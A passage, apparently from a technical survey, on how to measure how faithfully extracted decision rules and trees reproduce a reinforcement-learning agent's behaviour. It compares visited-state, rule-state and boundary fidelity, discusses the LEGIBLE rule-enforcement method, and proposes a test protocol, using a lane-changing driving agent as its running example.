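Suppose the investigator samples times to collision uniformly from 0 to 15 seconds. The strip from 10 to 10.5 takes up one thirtieth of that range, so 89 random queries have a 95% chance of landing in it at least once. With 100 queries, she could use 10 for bisection and 90 for exploration. Using all 100 for bisection would give her more precision than she needs.

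When there is only one quantity, an even grid works better still. Thirty queries at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 seconds and so on are sure to include a state in the strip, at 10.25. They also show that the agent switches somewhere between 2.75 and 3.25. She can then bisect around each of the three switching points, using 7 queries for each to locate it to within 0.004 seconds, for a total of 51 queries.

A grid becomes impossible with many quantities, but random queries may still work, because their chance of success depends on the region's share of the states and not on the number of quantities. If the quirk depends only on the time to collision ahead, it still covers one thirtieth of the highway scenes, and 89 random scenes are again enough. If it also requires particular positions and speeds of several other cars, its share may be so small that random queries will practically never find it.

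Exploring with random positions and speeds also produces many scenes that can't occur, as box sampling did, so the agent's own recordings are a useful supplement. In light traffic the agent spends most of its time above 8 seconds, so a longer log might well include a lane change at 10.25 seconds. The investigator could then bisect between that state and its neighbours to find both edges of the strip.

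## Measuring fidelity on visited states and at the boundary

Suppose the investigator has two trees for the lane-changing agent, which switches at 3 seconds. She fitted the first to the light-traffic log, and its threshold is 5 seconds. She fitted the second to the same log plus her ten bisection queries, and its threshold is 2.999 seconds. On a new recording from the same traffic, both trees agree with the agent in every state, so this test shows no benefit from the queries. On states spread evenly between 2 and 4 seconds, the first tree agrees with the agent in 50% of them and the second in almost 100%.

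A test can just as easily be biased against rules fitted to logged states. A sample taken only from states near the lane-change boundary may contain no examples of the agent speeding up on an open road, and testing the resulting rules on boundary states alone would not reveal this gap. Any single score partly measures how closely the test states resemble the states used to fit the rules, so a fair comparison of two samples needs test states of both kinds.

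### Three kinds of fidelity, return and threshold distance

Three distributions of test states are useful for measuring fidelity:

- Fidelity on visited states uses the agent's own runs.
- Fidelity on the rules' states uses runs in which the extracted rules choose the actions. The investigator records where they lead and queries the agent in each state.
- Boundary fidelity uses states within a stated distance h of the agent's decision boundary, such as 1 second.

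The states an agent visits can be very different from those its extracted rules reach when they are in control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) used a decision tree in place of an agent that balances a pole on a cart, and measured how well the two agreed on the same offline states. The agent kept the pole nearly vertical, but under the tree's control it swung about 0.5 radians (29 degrees) to either side. If the offline states came from the agent's runs, few of them can have been near those extremes.

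Investigators who train a tree with DAgger, as Zhang and colleagues did, already collect labelled states from the tree's own runs. They should still test the tree on new runs, because they fitted it to the old ones.

High fidelity on the states the rules visit can also be misleading. Rules that steer Ms Pac-Man into a corner and keep pushing against the wall may match the agent at every step if the agent would push the same way there. This might help explain why the logistic model of Qian and colleagues had a low return despite 82.9% fidelity, but their definition of fidelity doesn't specify whether the agent or the surrogate was in control during the 100 test episodes.

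Boundary fidelity depends on the width of the band. Suppose there are two actions and one threshold, the extracted threshold is off by e, and the test states are spread evenly up to a distance h on either side of the true one. Then

boundary fidelity = 1 − min(e, h)/(2h)

For an error of 1 second, this gives 50% with h = 1 and 75% with h = 2. With h = 1, larger errors also score 50%, as does a rule that never changes lane, so the investigator should also report the distance between the two thresholds. For the tree fitted to the log, that distance is 2 seconds.

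Return is still useful for judging a replacement, but it doesn't show in which states a surrogate and its teacher choose different actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compared trees of up to 1,024 leaves with their teachers by return. In Lunar Lander, the tree got a much higher return than the network, possibly because the network was overfitted. Unless the difference is due to chance, the two must choose different actions in some states.

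The same paper's trees for Mountain Car grew to as many as 340 leaves when the limit allowed it. In Engelhardt and colleagues' experiment, a single test was enough to earn nearly the same return as the network. The two experiments used different networks, but many of the extra leaves probably reproduce details of the network's decision boundary that hardly affect the return.

### Two surrogates with opposite strengths

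Suppose the investigator records 10,000 states in slightly denser traffic, and 100 of them are spread evenly within 1 second of the agent's threshold. Surrogate 1 changes lane below 4 seconds and otherwise matches the agent perfectly. Surrogate 2 changes lane below 3.1 seconds, but often holds its speed on an open road where the agent would speed up.

| | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 |
|---|---|---|
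| Correct outside the band | 9,900 of 9,900 | 9,108 of 9,900 |
| Correct inside the band | 50 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Fidelity on visited states | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Boundary fidelity | 50% | 95% |
| Distance between thresholds | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |

If w is the share of visited states inside the band, then

fidelity on visited states = (1 − w) × fidelity outside the band + w × fidelity inside it

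With w = 0.01, even a surrogate that is wrong in every state near the boundary can score 99%.

Surrogate 1 is the better replacement for the agent in this traffic. It disagrees with the agent in 1 in 200 visited states, compared with about 1 in 13 for surrogate 2. It also better summarizes what the agent usually does. An engineer who wants to know how close the agent gets to the car ahead before changing lanes should use surrogate 2, but shouldn't trust its rules about speeding up.

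The ranking also depends on the traffic. If each surrogate's accuracy inside the band and its accuracy outside it do not change, surrogate 2 has the higher fidelity on visited states once more than about 15% of those states fall inside the band. Heavy congestion could therefore reverse the ranking even if the agent and the rules stay the same.

The boundary figures are also less precise than the overall ones. With 100 states in the band, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is about 10 percentage points. A recording of 1,000 states would contain only about ten such states, and the light-traffic log contains almost none, so the investigator will usually have to generate test states to measure boundary fidelity.

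### Testing rules by enforcing them

Another way to test extracted rules is to make the agent obey them. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, used this idea to look for weaknesses in trained agents. They called their method LEGIBLE and tested it on DQN agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks from highway-env, the simulator that Samadi and colleagues also used. It works as follows:

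1. Record the agent for 600 episodes.
2. For each action, learn positive rules for when the agent takes it and negative rules for when the agent avoids it. Keep a rule only if it is at least 90% accurate and applies in at least 1% of states.
3. Generalise each rule to similar situations. In Pac-Man, this means rotating it by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In the driving tasks, it means swapping left and right or applying the rule to other vehicles.
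4. Run the agent while enforcing the original rule together with its generalised versions. If the positive rules that apply all name the same action, the agent must take it. Otherwise the negative rules block certain actions, and the agent takes the best of the rest according to its own estimates.
5. Compare the return with that of the unguided agent. If enforcing the rules raises it significantly, they have exposed a weakness.

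In one Pac-Man level, for example, the agent avoided going north when there was a wall and no food to the north. Walking into a wall wastes a step and loses 1 point. The same rule should hold in every direction, but the agent had not fully learned it for the others, so enforcing it in those directions raised the agent's return.

Each Pac-Man level had about 85 to 122 rule sets per agent, and between 8% and 16% of them exposed weaknesses, depending on the level. Randomly generated rules exposed weaknesses in at most 4% of cases, and blocking or forcing random actions did so in at most 2%. This suggests that the symmetries helped.

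Results were more mixed in the five driving tasks. LEGIBLE's rate was between 5% and 16%, but random rules did better in three of the tasks, reaching 24% in one. The paper's text gives LEGIBLE's range as 5% to 24%, but its tables show that the 24% came from random rules. The 5% rate could be mostly chance, because the researchers used a significance threshold of 0.05.

Combining several successful rule sets for each agent raised the average return in the highway-fast task from 48.1 to 193.8, about fourfold. Doubling the training raised it only to 74.3. In the ordinary highway task, the combined rules raised the return from 41.7 to 110.4, about 2.6 times as much. A poster by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, gives the fourfold gain for "Highway environment" without distinguishing the two tasks.

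These gains, though impressive, can only come from states where the enforced rules and the agent disagree, because enforcing a rule changes nothing when the agent would have taken the same action anyway. They are therefore not evidence that the rules describe the agent faithfully. LEGIBLE instead checks fidelity by requiring each rule to reach 90% accuracy on the recorded states it covers.

A misplaced boundary could help a rule pass the enforcement test. Suppose the rule miner puts the lane-change threshold at 5 seconds when the agent's is 3. Enforcing the rule makes the agent change lane earlier, and if this prevents crashes, the return rises. The agent would then have a weakness, but the mined rule would still be wrong about when the agent changes lane. An investigator could check for this by enforcing the original rule without its generalised versions and counting how often it changes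 the agent's action.

LEGIBLE also locates boundaries imprecisely, because it divides each numerical quantity into intervals, usually ten, and a rule can only refer to whole intervals. With ten equal intervals between 0 and 20 seconds, it could place the lane-change threshold at 2 or 4 seconds but not at 3. It learns negative rules from states where an action has the lowest estimated value, so these rules show where the action becomes the worst choice. That boundary may be far from where the agent stops choosing the action.

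*ORCAID* adapted the enforcement test to continuous actions by mirroring the extracted rules. In Hopper, the mirrored *ORCAID* rules improved the agent in 92% of trials and mirrored decision-tree rules in 89%. But decision trees were generally worse than *ORCAID* at replacing the agent, and in some tasks they earned less than 75% of its return. Rules may therefore help find an agent's weaknesses even if they replace it poorly.

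### What the main studies compared

Many recent papers still measure fidelity only on recorded states. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted each agent's tree to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and measured fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs. Such a test is easier if the held-out pairs are chosen at random from the same episodes as the training pairs, because most test states will then have a nearly identical neighbour, one step earlier or later, in the training data. Holding out whole episodes avoids this.

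Other scores count some mismatches at the decision boundary as agreement. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a PPO agent that changes the connections in a power grid. Their 100-leaf tree matched the agent's top action in 78.3% of test states, but top-three agreement was 99.9%.

The second figure suggests that the tree's mistakes are usually among actions that rank highly, which is reassuring if the tree is to replace the agent. But close to a boundary between two actions, both normally rank in the top three, so a surrogate can put the threshold in the wrong place without lowering this figure. The tree's main behaviour also leads to just two switching actions, so a list of three could include both almost all the time without showing when the agent prefers one to the other.

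The table compares the designs of the main studies. The last column covers comparisons of visited and boundary states as training data for the same agent.

| Study | Training states | Test states | Scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coppens and colleagues | Agent's runs | Separate runs of the agent and the rules | Return | No |
| Samadi and colleagues | Counterfactual states | None reported for the rules | Validity of the counterfactuals | No |
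| Liu and colleagues | Selected boundary states, or the whole log for the trees | Agent's runs, and surrogate's runs for return | Agreement, numerical error, return | Yes, but with different surrogates |
| Qian and colleagues | 36 or 153 selected states | 100 episodes for fidelity | Agreement, return | No |
| *ORCAID* | Perturbed states from the agent's and surrogate's runs | Test data, and surrogate's runs for return | Squared error, return | No |
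| Engelhardt and colleagues | Agent's runs, a box, or surrogate's runs | Surrogate's runs | Return | No boundary sample |
| Pokou | Active or uniform queries | 100,000 states for disagreement | Disagreement, boundary error | No visited states |
| Tappler and colleagues | Agent's runs | Recorded states, and runs with enforced rules | Rule accuracy, return | No |

None of these studies settles which kind of sample gives more faithful rules. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 also found no study that fits one set of rules to an agent's visited states and another set of the same kind to its boundary states, then tests both sets on the same states.

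Liu and colleagues came closest, but their comparison changed both the data and the type of surrogate. They could have avoided this by fitting the same tree learner to the full log, to the selected states, and to a random subset of the same size as the selection.

Besides agreement, they report the mean absolute error and the root mean square deviation between the outputs of the agent and the surrogate, but these two scores add little. If the outputs are action numbers, confusing action 0 with action 3 adds three times as much to the mean absolute error as confusing it with action 1, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

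Liu and colleagues also plotted the decision regions for two environments and concluded that the boundaries had not changed after the selection. This is closer to what an engineer would want to know, but they judged the plots by eye, and such plots only work when a state consists of two quantities.

### A test that an investigator could run

An investigator who can query the agent and run a simulator could compare the two kinds of sample directly:

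1. Set aside whole episodes of the agent's runs before fitting any rules.
2. Fit the same rule learner, with the same limit on the number of rules, once to visited states and once to boundary states. Give both samples the same budget of labelled states, including every query used to find the boundary.
3. Measure fidelity on the held-out episodes.
4. Run each set of rules in the simulator, query the agent in the states they reach, and measure fidelity there. Record the return as well.
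5. Choose pairs of held-out states in which the agent acts differently. Bisect between them to find the agent's threshold, then do the same for each set of rules and compare the thresholds.
6. Generate test states on both sides of the agent's thresholds, within the stated band, and measure boundary fidelity.

The investigator should bracket the agent's switching threshold in several situations because it may vary between them. Suppose the agent changes lane at 2.4 seconds when driving at 15 metres a second, at 3 seconds at 20, and at 4.2 seconds at 30. A rule with a fixed threshold of 3 seconds would show no error if she tested it only at 20 metres a second. Across all three speeds, its largest error is 1.2 seconds, at 30 metres a second.

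The test needs fairly few queries if the agent always takes the same action in the same state. For 40 pairs of states that are 6 seconds apart, seven queries per pair narrow each threshold to within 0.05 seconds, or 280 queries in total. Testing ten states around each threshold takes another 400. States around the same threshold resemble each other, so adding thresholds improves the test more than adding states around each one. The pairs have to be different from those used to generate the training data, or the rules fitted to boundary states would have an unfair advantage.

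She should also query a few hundred states chosen at random from a wide range of possible scenes. Bisection can miss narrow regions where the agent behaves unusually, and both sets of rules would then look better than they are.

Before scoring the rules, the investigator should discard generated states that could never occur. She can immediately remove scenes with overlapping cars or impossible speeds. If the agent sees several images at once, they must also form a plausible sequence. Samadi and colleagues point out that the cars in four successive images must move realistically. If a threshold lies only among impossible scenes, she should leave it out of the comparison.

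Other states are harder to judge. She can try to reach them in the simulator by changing what the other drivers do, since the agent's own choices may never lead there. Failing to reach a state doesn't prove it is impossible, so she should report the scores with and without the doubtful states.

Finally, she should repeat the test on several agents trained from different random starting points. With a single agent, the rules from one sample might do better just because of where that agent's decision boundaries lie.
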